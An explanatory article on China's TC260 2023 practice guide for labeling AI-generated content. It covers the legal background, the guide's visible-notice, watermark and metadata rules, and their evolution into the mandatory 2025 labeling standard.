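# TC260's 2023 practice guide on labeling AI-generated content

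## The labeling duty before August 2023 and the committee that wrote the guide

On 25 August 2023 the secretariat of TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, issued a short technical guide, 生成式人工智能服务内容标识方法 ("Methods for Labeling Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Content"). It explains how companies and individuals that offer generative AI services to the public in China should label the text, images, audio and video their systems produce. Chinese law already required them to label such content, but only in general terms. The guide specified sizes, positions and a data format for the labels, which made compliance measurable. Following the guide is voluntary, but in 2025 Chinese regulators made a revised set of labeling specifications compulsory.

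### TC260 and its documents

TC260 dates from 15 April 2002, according to *National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee*, an entry in the cyber policy database of UNIDIR, a United Nations research institute. The committee still had that name when it published the guide. By February 2024 its documents carried a new Chinese name, though its number stayed the same. Translators give the new name as National Cybersecurity Standardization Technical Committee or, in Xinhua's *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024), as National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity.

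The Standardization Administration of China (SAC), the national standards agency, formed TC260. SESEC (2024), a European-funded project that follows Chinese standardization, places the committee under the leadership of SAC, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content and AI services. In December 2024 the committee's chairman, Wang Jingtao, was also a vice-administrator of CAC. The regulator behind the labeling rules therefore helps lead the committee that explains how to meet them, which probably gives TC260's papers more weight than their formal status would suggest. Outside experts do much of the detailed work. More than 900 of them, from over 300 organizations, attended the committee's December 2024 meetings, where one of seven working groups dealt with new technologies, including AI.

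Whether a company must follow a TC260 text depends on the type of text. China has two grades of national standard, both issued by SAC. Mandatory standards have the prefix GB, and companies must follow them. The newsletter Geopolitechs, in *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, describes the authority of mandatory standards as "almost equivalent to law and regulations" and says compliance staff may find them more useful than the law because they contain the technical detail. Recommended standards have the prefix GB/T, and companies may choose not to apply them.

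TC260 also publishes papers of its own that are not national standards, including technical documents. These often serve as a preliminary step toward a national standard, or as "quasi-standards" until there is one, according to *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?* (Geopolitechs, 2024). An example is TC260-003, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2024), which the committee issued in February 2024. Within three months, TC260 had released a draft recommended standard that included most of its content.

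The labeling guide belongs to a different series, the practice guides, which the committee's secretariat issues. According to the preface to TC260's *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026), a draft guide on the safe use of AI applications, practice guides are meant to spread knowledge of cybersecurity standards and offer practical guidance on laws, policies, standards and topical incidents. The preface also calls them "standards-related technical documents", so the two series are not sharply distinct. They do have different issuers and codes, and a practice guide's code contains the letters PG. The committee adopted guidelines for drafting and managing the series on 21 October 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted TC260 cybersecurity standards practice guidelines* (2024), too late to have governed the labeling guide.

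SESEC's *China’s Standardization of Artificial Intelligence Security* (2025) reports complaints from TC260's own experts that most AI security standards are voluntary, that the penalties for ignoring them are unclear, and that many smaller firms comply superficially or not at all. A practice guide has even less formal standing than a recommended standard. Still, a company that followed one could cite it to officials as the regulator's own committee's guidance on how to interpret the law.

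### The kinds of label

A single picture can carry every kind of label the guide covers. Suppose someone asks an AI app for a picture of a cat on a balcony and saves the file. The words "Generated by AI" appear in the lower corner. This is an explicit label, which users can see or, in audio, hear. The app has also changed many pixel values by amounts too small to notice, in a pattern from which the right software can recover the provider's name. This is an implicit watermark. The file also contains file metadata, which is descriptive data stored alongside the content. Here, the metadata entry is a short text with the provider's name and an identification number for the picture. The watermark and the metadata entry are both implicit labels, because users do not readily perceive them.

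A screenshot of a labeled picture creates a new file without the original's metadata, so that implicit label is lost. The other implicit label, the watermark, is part of the image and may survive.

The terms "explicit label" and "implicit label" were settled only in the mandatory standard of 2025, which defines them by whether users can perceive the label. The 2023 guide used somewhat different terms, which Inside Privacy (2023), the blog of the law firm Covington, lists as prompt text, "explicit watermarks" (semi-transparent words across a background), implicit watermarks and metadata. The blog also translates 标识, the Chinese word for label, as "tag", and calls the guide the "Tagging Standard", although the guide is not a standard in the Chinese sense.

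### The legal duty, 2019 to 2023

OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), a newsletter's study of the system, traces the labeling duty to provisions on online audio and video that CAC, the culture ministry and the broadcasting regulator issued in 2019, effective 1 January 2020. Article 11 required a "prominent" label on inauthentic audio or video made or spread with deep learning or virtual reality. It also prohibited using these techniques to spread fake news. The provisions covered only audio and video and contained no technical test of what counted as prominent.

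The next instrument extended the labeling duty to platforms that pass content on. CAC and three other departments issued provisions on algorithmic recommendation, meaning the systems that select what each user is shown, which took effect on 1 March 2022. Article 9 requires the operator of such a system to maintain a library of features for recognizing illegal and undesirable information. An operator that discovers synthetic content without a prominent label must add one before transmitting the content further. CAC seems to regard these provisions as the start of the labeling system. *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* (Geopolitechs, 2026) translates an article by Yu Yonghe, head of the regulator's Network Management Technology Bureau, who begins his history of the system with the recommendation provisions and does not mention those of 2019.

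The Deep Synthesis Provisions, issued by CAC, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security in November 2022, introduced both visible and hidden labels. They took effect on 10 January 2023. "Deep synthesis" is the regulators' term for technology that uses deep learning, virtual reality and other generative algorithms to create text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. Article 23 lists six families of this technology, ranging from question-and-answer dialogue to face swapping and 3D reconstruction. The term therefore covers chatbots and image generators as well as what English speakers call deepfakes.

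Article 16 is the basis for implicit labels, although it does not use the word "implicit". In AGORA's English translation, *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), providers must use technical measures to attach symbols "that do not impact users' usage" to whatever users produce or edit with the service. This duty applies whether or not the content could fool anyone. Providers must also store logs. OCPL reads the labeling duty as requiring marks that users cannot perceive, which is the natural reading, though an unobtrusive visible mark would arguably fit the words too.

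Article 17, on visible labels, is conditional. It applies to services that "might cause confusion or mislead the public", and it requires providers of these services to put a conspicuous label in a reasonable position on the content. The article names several such services:

- dialogue and writing tools that simulate a natural person
- synthetic or imitated voices
- the generation, swapping or manipulation of faces, and the manipulation of gestures
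- realistic immersive scenes
- any other service that generates or significantly alters content

The last item is broad enough to cover almost any generative AI product, so the only real limit is the likelihood of confusion, and the provisions do not define confusion. Providers of services outside Article 17 need only offer a function for adding a prominent label and tell users that it exists.

Article 18 bars any organization or individual from using technical means to delete, alter or conceal either kind of label, so the ban applies to users and sellers of removal tools as well as providers.

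In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other bodies published separate rules for generative AI, the Interim Measures (*生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, 2023), which took effect on 15 August. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China, including services provided through a programming interface. Companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public are exempt. The only sentence on labels, in Article 12, requires providers to label generated content such as images and video in accordance with the Deep Synthesis Provisions. It adds no new kind of label or further detail. If a provider violates the Interim Measures and no other law sets a penalty, Article 21 allows the authorities to warn the provider, criticize it publicly or order it to correct the fault, and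 to suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

### What the rules left open

By mid-August 2023, the provider of the cat picture knew that the image needed a mark that would not disturb its users and, if the image might mislead people, a conspicuous label in a reasonable position. It did not know how tall the letters had to be, whether a corner was a reasonable position, or what the hidden mark should record. None of the four instruments set a format for the hidden mark. Because each provider could write the mark in its own way, it was also hard for platforms with duties under Article 9 of the recommendation provisions to check incoming files for it.

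Chinese commentators describe the early rules similarly. Huanqiu's expert commentary *给人工智能生成合成内容贴上数字标识* treats the 2022 labeling clauses as principles that the 2025 rules developed into technical requirements. Geopolitechs writes that ambiguous regulations without practical guidance frustrated the industry.

The guide addressed these omissions but seems to have filled the gap only in part. It gave providers figures to work with from August 2023, but they had no legal force. Sixteen months after the guide's release, SESEC's *Landscape of Artificial Intelligence Security Standards in China* (2024) still found that the Interim Measures lacked sufficient technical standards, and it matched Article 12 with the mandatory labeling standard that TC260 was then drafting. Yu's history goes directly from the Interim Measures to the 2025 rules without mentioning the guide.

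### Drafting and consultation

TC260 gave companies three days to comment on the guide. It published a draft on 8 August 2023, a week before the Interim Measures took effect, and closed the comment period on 11 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on Practice Guide to Cybersecurity Standards* (2023). The final text followed two weeks later. By comparison, TC260 accepted comments for about two months on its May 2024 draft recommended standard on generative AI security. The timing in 2023 suggests that the committee wanted providers to have instructions at about the time Article 12 began to apply to them.

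Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Practice Guide to Cybersecurity Standards on Generative artificial intelligence service content* (2023) gives the guide's legal basis as the Cybersecurity Law and the Interim Measures, and its purpose as helping providers label better and assisting regulatory oversight. Despite the guide's status, Covington's lawyers advised companies with plans for the Chinese market to consider the labeling requirements during product development. They also said it was uncertain how the authorities would enforce the requirements against the various companies involved in a service.

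The consultation led to few visible changes in the text. Akin's *Technical Committee Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standards* (2023), a law firm's note on the draft, describes a notice such as "AI-Generated" in the corners of the screen that takes up at least 0.3% of the screen's area or is at least 20 pixels high. Covington's account of the final version gives the same minimum size and placement. The two summaries overlap on few other points, so other parts of the guide may have changed.

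Mok (2023), in *National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee, Practice Guidelines for Cybersecurity Standards*, names the committee's secretariat as the guide's issuer, and none of the law firms' accounts identifies the drafters more specifically than the committee. Later practice guides give more detail. The 2026 draft on AI applications credits state bodies, including the China Electronics Standardization Institute and a data and technology center under the central cyberspace authorities, along with Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Ant Group, Kuaishou and ByteDance's cloud business Volcano Engine. A similar mix of state institutes and large platforms may well have written the 2023 labeling guide, but the 2026 list is not proof of that.

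## What the 2023 guide tells providers to do

The guide addresses only providers of generative AI services. The requirements and figures below come from Inside Privacy's *Labeling of AI Generated Content* (2023), an English summary by Covington's lawyers of the final Chinese text. The summary uses the Interim Measures' broad definition of a provider, which includes a company that offers its model to other firms through an API.

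### Notices that people can see or hear

The guide tells providers to put the basic visible label on the screen where the service shows its output, in one of two forms. The first is a line of text, such as "Generated by AI", that stays in view below the output or the input box. The second is an "explicit watermark", semi-transparent text spread evenly across the background. The lawyers mention 90% transparency as a setting that keeps the words visible without disturbing users. At that setting, black letters on a white page look pale grey, about 230 on a brightness scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white).

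Both forms are part of the app's window. If a user copies a chatbot's answer into an email, the notice is not copied with it, so nothing in the email shows that a machine wrote the text.

The guide tells providers to put a notice inside the picture for images and videos, preferably in a corner, so that it stays with the file. The minimum size, unchanged from the draft, is 0.3% of the screen or 20 pixels in height. Covington and Akin both write "screen", but the percentage presumably refers to the picture's area, since the notice is in the picture.

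The last visible notice applies when a service switches from a person to a machine. For example, an online shop may have staff answer questions during the day and a chatbot answer them in the same chat window at night. If customers could mistake one for the other, the provider should announce the switch in text or by voice, with words such as "Service provided by AI". Covington's lawyers don't mention a notice for the switch back to a person.

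In their summary, the guide makes only this handover notice conditional on a risk of confusion. The Deep Synthesis Provisions apply that condition to conspicuous labels in general, so a provider that follows the guide labels more content than the law requires. However, the provider does not have to judge whether a given image could mislead anyone.

The summary mentions no spoken notice for audio files. A synthetic voice recording therefore gets a visible notice in the app that made it and hidden labels in the file, but someone who receives the recording hears no warning when playing it. The omission is surprising because the Deep Synthesis Provisions list synthetic voices among the services that specifically need conspicuous labels.

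### How a provider hides a watermark and reads it back

Images, videos and audio should also contain an implicit watermark that includes at least the provider's name. The provider should have an interface or tool that can extract the watermark from content its service generated.

The guide names the "domains" in which a provider may embed the mark. A domain is a way of describing the content in numbers. A digital image, for example, is a grid of pixels, each with a brightness value, and embedding a mark in the *spatial domain* means changing those values directly. In the simplest method, the software makes a pixel's value even to store a 0 and odd to store a 1. A change in brightness from 142 to 143 is invisible, but a program that knows which pixels to check can read the bits back. Saving the image as a compressed JPEG file scrambles the message, because it changes many values by a step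 or two.

A sturdier spatial method spreads each bit over many pixels. The provider keeps a secret pattern with equal numbers of +1s and −1s in random order, one for each pixel. To store a bit *b*, which is either +1 or −1, the software adds *b* times the pattern to the picture, so that every pixel becomes one step brighter or darker. To read the bit, the software multiplies each pixel by its pattern value and averages the results:

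average of (pixel × pattern) = *b* + average of (original pixel × pattern)

The last term is noise from the picture itself, which is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pixels. For a block of 256×256 pixels whose brightness typically varies by 50 steps, the noise is about 50/256, or 0.2, so the bit, at +1 or −1, stands out clearly. A name needs many more bits, since ten Chinese characters take up 240 bits in UTF-8, the most common text encoding. Practical systems therefore filter out much of the picture's detail before averaging, and add spare bits that let the software correct errors.

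To add a mark in the *transform domain*, the software represents the picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine texture. It slightly changes the strength of selected patterns and converts the result back into pixels. A reading tool repeats the first step and checks the strengths of the selected patterns. JPEG compression uses a similar representation and discards mainly the finest texture, so a mark in the coarser patterns is more likely to survive.

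The same methods apply to sound and video. Digital audio is a list of air-pressure measurements, 44,100 per second on a CD. A provider working in the *time domain* changes those measurements directly, for example by adding a very faint echo whose delay represents a 0 or a 1. In the *transform domain*, it adjusts the strength of particular frequencies, ideally ones that louder sounds nearby will cover. For video, Covington's lawyers use the term *spatiotemporal domain*, which means that the software changes pixel values in a pattern that runs across successive frames as well as within each frame.

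These categories describe where the signal goes, and a provider must separately decide when to add it. A Chinese survey by 刘, 苏 and colleagues, *AIGC视觉内容生成与溯源研究进展*, classifies watermarking methods for generated images by whether the mark is added before, during or after generation. The methods described above suit the "after" group, because a provider can apply them to a finished picture from any model. A model trained to produce marked pictures fits the guide's two domains less neatly, but nothing in Covington's summary rules it out, as long as the provider can extract its own name from the result.

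### How much of the content must carry the mark

The guide sets the smallest piece of the original that must still contain the complete watermark, because people crop pictures and cut clips.

| Content | Permitted domains | Pieces that must contain the whole watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Spatial or transform | Any area above 50% of the image and at least 384×384 pixels |
| Video | Spatiotemporal or transform | Any continuous 5 seconds |
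| Audio | Time or transform | Any continuous 10 seconds |

Because the rule covers any five-second clip of a video, a provider that repeats its mark end to end must fit each copy into two and a half seconds. Otherwise, someone could cut a clip that starts just after one copy begins and ends before the next is complete. Longer copies would work only if the reading tool could join the end of one copy to the beginning of the next. For audio the equivalent limit is five seconds. A four-second video contains no five-second clip, so the coverage rule doesn't apply to it, but the general instruction to include a watermark does.

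For images, the rule applies to a piece only if it meets both conditions. The 384-pixel condition matters only when the image's shorter side is under 768 pixels. In larger images, any rectangular crop with more than half the area is also more than 384 pixels wide and high. For example, a 380×380 crop of a 512×512 image contains 55% of the picture but is still exempt.

### The figures applied to one picture

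Suppose the picture of the cat measures 1024×1024 pixels, or 1,048,576 in all. The minimum area for the visible notice, 0.3% of the picture, is then about 3,146 pixels, or a strip 20 pixels high and 157 wide. The words "Generated by AI" in letters 20 pixels high roughly fill that strip, so at this size a notice with the minimum letter height also has roughly the minimum area.

At other sizes the two minimums differ, and the provider can choose the easier one if they are alternatives, as the "or" in both law firms' accounts suggests. In a 4K picture (3840×2160 pixels), a notice that fills 0.3% of the area has letters about 56 pixels high, but 20-pixel letters also comply. When a phone shows that picture at a fifth of its size, the 20-pixel letters shrink to four pixels, too small to read. In a thumbnail of 256×256 pixels, 0.3% of the area is only 197 pixels, so a notice with letters five pixels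 high complies. A provider's engineers can easily check both minimums, but they guarantee a legible notice only in medium-sized pictures.

The hidden watermark has to withstand more cropping than the visible notice. Trimming the bottom 40 rows off the cat picture removes the notice in the lower corner, but the remaining 96% of the image must still contain the whole watermark. A 725×725 pixel crop, just over half the area, must also contain it. A 384×384 crop, only 14% of the area, doesn't have to, and neither does any quarter of the picture, so a crop of just the cat's face can often lack the watermark.

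A single mark in one place cannot satisfy this rule. Strips 513 pixels wide from the left and right sides each cover just over half the picture, but they share only the middle two columns of pixels. The provider therefore has to repeat the watermark or spread it out. It can, for example, divide the picture into sixteen tiles of 256×256 pixels and write the full mark into each. Any crop at least 511 pixels wide and high contains a complete tile, and every crop with more than half the area is at least 513 pixels each way. The tiles satisfy the rule for crops that haven't been resized, but if someone also shrinks the picture, the reading tool must work out the new scale before it can find them.

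### The entry in the file's metadata

When a service saves generated content as a file, the provider should add an entry to the file's metadata in this form:

`AIGC: {"ServiceProvider": value1, "Time": value2, "ContentID": value3}`

AIGC is a common abbreviation for AI-generated content. The provider replaces the three values with its name, a time (presumably when the item was generated), and an identification number for the item. The guide also has rules on the length and format of each value, which Covington's lawyers mention but don't list.

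Unlike the watermark, the metadata entry has the same form for every provider. A social media company can write one short program that looks for the letters AIGC in each uploaded file and reads the provider's name. To read a watermark, the company would need the right provider's tool, and without the metadata it might have to try one tool after another. The summary mentions no common watermark format and no duty to share the tools with platforms or the public.

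The identification number could help officials trace a picture, even though the entry does not name the user. The Deep Synthesis Provisions require providers to keep logs, and if those logs include the number, officials who find the file could ask the provider when, and perhaps for whom, its system made the picture.

Anyone with suitable software can also delete the entry or write a false one. The three fields don't include a digital signature, which is a code that only the real provider could produce and others could check, so a forger could put a rival company's name into a genuine photograph's metadata and the entry would look valid. A report on synthetic content by NIST, the US standards institute, lists authenticating content and tracking its provenance separately from labeling. The guide's metadata entry is a form of labeling because it gives a file's claimed origin without proving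 it.

### What the guide leaves out

The guide provides less labeling for text than for images, video and audio. Covington's lawyers list implicit watermarks for those three formats but none for text. If a service saves text as a file, the file can carry the metadata entry, but a passage copied from a chat window has no label.

Hiding a signal in text is possible, but harder than in an image because text has no pixels to adjust by invisible amounts. The usual method adds the signal as the model writes. At each step, the model has several plausible next tokens (words or parts of words), and the watermarking software favors some of them according to a secret rule. A detector later checks whether those tokens appear more often than chance would explain. Short answers contain few tokens to count, and rewording can erase the pattern.

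Developers still disagreed about text watermarking two years after the guide. *Indicator Watermarking* (Future of Life Institute, 2025), a comparison of major AI companies, reports that Google DeepMind watermarks text with its SynthID system but opens the online detector only to approved journalists, media professionals and researchers. OpenAI had developed a text watermark but not introduced it, because it was concerned about tampering that changes a whole text, such as machine translation, and about stigma for people who use AI to write in English as a second language. *Watermarking for AI Content Detection* (Cao, 2025), a survey of techniques, treats text watermarking as a separate category alongside visual and audio methods, so it is an established line of research. TC260 may have left it out in 2023 because it considered the methods too immature for a general instruction, though no account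 of the drafting confirms this.

Virtual scenes, which the Deep Synthesis Provisions cover, are missing too. The mandatory standard of 2025, in the translation by Geopolitechs, includes them.

The guide instructs only providers, so it doesn't require a video site that receives the cat picture from a user to look for the AIGC entry or restore a lost notice. It covers only the production of content. In Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*, the law professor Zhang Linghan describes the 2025 Labeling Measures as covering the whole chain of production, dissemination and use.

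When one company runs an image model and another offers it to the public in an app, both may count as providers under the definition in the Interim Measures. Only the app company controls the screen with the constant notice, while the model company is better placed to embed the watermark. Covington's summary of the guide contains no rule for dividing the work or choosing whose name goes into the watermark, so the two companies would have to settle both points in their contract.

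The guide also lacks a general test of whether a watermark survives editing. The coverage rules address only cropping and cutting of otherwise unaltered content. They set no standard for pictures that have been compressed, resized, filtered for color or captured in a screenshot, or for audio played through a speaker and re-recorded. The summary also gives no maximum error rate for the reading tool, which could miss the provider's own watermarks or find them in ordinary photographs. A provider could use the fragile even-and-odd method, repeat the watermark often enough to satisfy the coverage rule, and still lose it the first time a user sends the picture through an app that compresses images.

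The guide is voluntary and sets no penalties. The sanctions in the Cyberspace Administration of China's Interim Measures apply to breaches of those measures, which require a label but don't specify its size. A provider whose label had letters 15 pixels high would fall short of the guide's minimum height but wouldn't necessarily break the law, because officials would still have to decide whether the label was conspicuous.

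## How the guide's contents became binding rules, 2023 to 2025

### The guide in safety assessments

For a few months in late 2023, TC260 planned to give the guide more force than a voluntary paper usually has. On 11 October 2023, less than seven weeks after issuing the guide, the committee published a draft of its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Clause 7(d) of the draft requires providers to label images, video and similar content "in accordance with TC260-PG-20233A", the guide's document code. The labels it lists are notices in the display area, text on images and videos, hidden watermarks in images, video and audio, file metadata, and labels for special service scenarios. The list has no audible notice for sound recordings, so Covington's summary probably omitted one because the guide did.

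The draft relied on filing, the registration that a provider completes with the authorities before launching a service. The provider would first have had to assess itself against every clause, record "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable" for each, and submit the results. A company whose notices had letters 15 pixels high would have had to report that it did not conform and explain why, or prove that it had achieved the same level of safety by other means. The guide would still not have been law, but a provider that ignored it would have faced extra paperwork and perhaps questions from officials.

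TC260 removed the guide's name from the final version of its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (February 2024). Clause 7(d) refers only to "relevant national regulations as well as national standards", in the translation by Georgetown University's research center CSET. China had no national standard on labeling at the time, and a practice guide does not count as one. On a literal reading, a provider could therefore comply with the clause by meeting the general duties in the Deep Synthesis Provisions.

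Every provider still had to assess its labeling and support the assessment with evidence. If the provider did the assessment itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for the safety and legal parts had to sign the report. Staff who needed to show that a label was "conspicuous" could compare it with the committee's own guide. The guide therefore probably still mattered in practice, though this is an inference from the procedure.

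The next version was a draft national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024). It refers to "standards documents", which could include a practice guide, although the difference in wording may come from the translation. The final standard of April 2025, GB/T 45654-2025, is the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). It keeps that phrase and also names the guide in its reference list, which is background and adds no requirements. The list omits the mandatory labeling standard, GB 45438-2025, which the authorities had issued eight weeks earlier, perhaps because the drafters had already settled the list.

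GB/T 45654-2025 also suggests how to test labeling. An assessor reads the company's internal rules and checks the labels on its images and videos. If the labels fail, the service fails the whole item on model output, even if it meets the other targets, such as keeping at least 90% of output free of the listed safety risks.

There is better evidence that regulators paid attention to labels than that companies followed the guide. Conventus Law (2024), a legal publisher, reported that labeling had become "a critical item of scrutiny" in algorithm filings and security assessments. This scrutiny gave companies a reason to label, but the report does not show that any of them adopted the guide's figures.

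### The drafts of September 2024

On 14 September 2024, CAC published drafts of the Labeling Measures and an accompanying mandatory national standard. The public had one month to comment on the measures and two months to comment on the standard, compared with three days for the guide.

The drafts already contained the largest change from the guide. According to Conventus Law, they required providers to put implicit labels in file metadata but only encouraged watermarks. TC260's draft safety requirements still listed watermarks in October 2023, so regulators seem to have changed their approach over the next eleven months.

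The visible-label rules in the draft measures named services that imitate human voices or generate or alter faces, and added a general category for other confusing content. Conventus Law inferred that a provider of images without faces probably needed only to offer a labeling function, so an AI-generated image of a cat on a balcony might have needed no notice. The final measures refer to images and audio in general, and the final standard lists text-to-image services among the typical cases for an explicit label.

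According to SESEC, European companies asked how to label content that is only partly AI-made and how to choose between the draft's three grades of certainty. The final standard has no rule for partly AI-made content. It assigns a number to each grade of certainty but adds no criteria for choosing between them.

### Who must do what under the 2025 Labeling Measures

CAC, the industry ministry, the Ministry of Public Security and the broadcasting regulator published the final measures on 14 March 2025, together with GB 45438-2025. Both took effect on 1 September 2025. In an official Q&A translated by Geopolitechs, CAC says that the measures assign responsibilities and the standard specifies how to carry them out. Article 11 of the measures requires service providers to comply with mandatory national standards, which include GB 45438-2025. Undersized letters in a label, which only went against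 advice in 2023, now breach a binding standard. The measures set no penalties of their own, and Article 13 leaves these to existing laws and regulations.

Providers have the most duties. AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), an English text of the measures, shows that the duty to add explicit labels still depends on Article 17 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions, and therefore on the risk of confusing the public. In Covington's summary, the guide's basic notices had no such condition. Providers must add implicit labels to metadata in all cases. They must also describe their labels in the user agreement and submit labeling materials when they file algorithms or undergo safety assessments. This last duty makes labeling part of the approval process, where TC260 had tried to put the guide in October 2023.

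If a service lets users download, copy or export content, the provider must ensure that the file contains an explicit label. This addresses a weakness of the guide's on-screen notices, which are not copied with the text. It may not fully solve the problem, because a few copied sentences are not obviously a "file".

App stores must ask developers whether their apps offer generative AI services. If so, the store checks the developer's labeling materials before listing the app.

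Platforms that publish users' content must check the metadata of incoming files. Article 6 sets three grades, which correspond to the values of the "Label" field in the standard's metadata:

| What the platform finds | Notice beside the content | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata that identifies the content as AI-generated | It is AI-generated | 1 |
| No such metadata, but the user declares the content AI-generated | It may be AI-generated | 2 |
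| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI | It is suspected to be AI-generated | 3 |

Suppose a user saves the cat picture from the AI app and posts it on a social network. The network finds the metadata entry and tells viewers that the picture is AI-generated. If the user posts a screenshot instead, the metadata entry is lost. If the user then declares that the picture is AI-generated, the network shows only the weaker "may be" notice, even though the user is most likely to know. If the user says nothing but the words in the corner survive, the network should mark the picture as suspected. If the user has also cropped out the words, the network needs some other trace to mark it as suspected. Yu Yonghe, the CAC bureau head, explains in the article translated by Geopolitechs that the rules do not require the network to run detection software.

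In all three cases, the platform also adds its own name or code and a content number to the metadata. The file keeps only the most recent platform's details. Yu writes that recording the whole chain would make tracing easier but raise the costs of transmission, storage and processing.

Users must declare AI-generated content when they post it and use the platform's labeling function. Article 10 also prohibits anyone from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or concealing labels, or supplying tools to do so. The Deep Synthesis Provisions already prohibited deleting, altering and concealing labels. The ban on forgery is a useful addition, because a false label could discredit a genuine photograph.

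The measures also allow users to request content without an explicit label. Under Article 9, the provider may agree once the user agreement sets out the user's labeling duties and responsibility for the content. The provider must keep logs, including who received the content, for at least six months. In its official text, CAC describes the exception as a response to practical needs in society and industry, and adds that users must declare and label the content before publishing it. An advertising agency, for example, could obtain a picture without a visible label to work on. The exception covers only explicit labels, so the file should still contain the metadata entry.

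### The guide and the mandatory standard compared

The full specification is in the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity technology—Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), the official text of GB 45438-2025. The 2023 column below follows Covington's summary in Inside Privacy.

| | 2023 guide | GB 45438-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Image notice | 0.3% of the screen or 20 pixels high, preferably in a corner | Letters at least 5% of the shortest side, at an edge or corner |
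| Video notice | Same as for images, no duration given | Same letter height as for images, in the opening frames, for at least 2 seconds |
| Audio notice | None mentioned | Spoken words or the Morse rhythm for "AI" |
| Text notice | On the screen, near the text or in the background | On the screen, or within the text as words or a small "AI" mark |
| Switch from a person to AI | Notice if users might be confused | No separate rule |
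| Virtual scenes | None mentioned | Notice in the opening frame, letters at least 5% of the shortest side |
| Metadata fields | Three: provider, time, content number | Seven, with no time field |
| Implicit watermark | Called for in images, video and audio | Permitted, not required |

On the 1024×1024 picture of the cat, the new minimum letter height is about 51 pixels (5% of the shortest side), two and a half times the guide's minimum. Because the new minimum scales with the picture, it also fixes the guide's problem with very large and very small images. Letters in a 4K picture must be 108 pixels high, so they are still about 22 pixels high when a phone shows the picture at a fifth of its size. Letters in a 256×256 thumbnail must be about 13 pixels high, whereas five pixels could satisfy the guide.

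The standard is also stricter about wording. A written notice must contain "AI" or its Chinese equivalent, and the word for "generated" or "synthesized". One of the standard's examples has eight Chinese characters, which are roughly square, so it would take up about 40% of the cat picture's width. The shorter "AI生成" ("AI-generated") also complies and takes up less than half that width.

The gain is less clear for video. The standard requires the notice only at the start, so a clip cut from the middle can lack a visible label.

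The binding rules add an audible label for audio, which the guide apparently lacked. A provider can have the eight-character notice spoken at normal speed, which the standard gives as about 120 to 160 characters a minute, so the notice lasts three to four seconds. Alternatively, the provider can use four tones, short–long and short–short, which are the Morse code for A and I. According to Yu, the drafters introduced the tones for recordings that are too short for speech or otherwise unsuitable. The tones are less intrusive than speech, but people who do not know the convention may not recognize them as a label. The measures also let a provider put a notice on the app's screen instead, but a file that users download must contain its own label.

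The metadata entry changed from three fields to seven. "ContentProducer" and "ProduceID" replace the guide's "ServiceProvider" and "ContentID". "Label" holds the grade of certainty, and "ReservedCode1" and "ReservedCode2" are reserved fields for the provider and the platform. The remaining two fields, "ContentPropagator" and "PropagateID", identify the platform and its number for the content. When a provider first creates the entry, it fills these two fields with its own details. A provider can give its name or a code. According to Geopolitechs, TC260 issued a separate practice guide on provider codes at the same time as the measures.

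The standard has no field for the guide's "Time" value, and CAC's explanations do not discuss the omission. The drafters may have considered the field unnecessary, since a provider can look up the content number in its logs.

Unlike the guide's format, the standard's reserved fields offer some protection against forged entries. A provider can choose to store security information in the first field, and the standard's example is a digital signature based on a hash, a short code calculated from the data. The sample value is only 160 bits long, which is typical of a plain hash and shorter than most digital signatures. A plain hash would not stop a forger, who could change the entry and calculate a new hash. Creating a signature requires a secret key, and platforms would need a way to check the signature.

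### Why watermarks became optional

GB 45438-2025 omits the guide's instructions on watermarks. Clause 6.2 permits labels within the content, such as digital watermarks, but Appendix A.2 states that the standard does not require them. The measures encourage providers to add them. The compulsory implicit label is the metadata entry, which is easier to remove than a watermark.

The reason CAC gives in its question-and-answer text is that implicit labels in text and watermarks in multimedia files are technically difficult or could be expensive for companies, while metadata is one of several cheaper methods. Yu's article adds that the industry regards watermarking as robust, but that it requires more technical skill than many small and medium-sized platforms have. He writes that, after wide consultation, the drafters chose a combination of explicit labels and metadata that was moderately difficult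 to implement.

The new duties for platforms help explain these reasons. A platform can check every provider's metadata with one program, but it would need a separate tool for each provider's watermarks unless the watermarks shared a format. This argument is partly an inference, because officials do not state it in full, but CAC describes the metadata entry as a convenient way for platforms to recognize AI content. Yu also says that work remains on digital watermarking and on getting platforms to recognize each other's implicit labels.

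Regulators replaced a method that was stronger in theory with one that many more companies could apply but that makes content harder to trace. A user can remove both the metadata and the visible notice by taking a screenshot and cropping out the words in the corner. A watermark that met the guide's coverage rule might have survived both steps, although the guide set no test for screenshots.

### What connects the two texts

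No official document presents the 2025 standard, GB 45438-2025, as a revision of the guide. The standard does not cite the guide, and its only normative reference is to the national standard for encoding Chinese characters. CAC's explanation and Yu's article trace the new labeling system to the rules on algorithmic recommendation, deep synthesis and generative AI. Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025) describes the system as implementing those three regulations.

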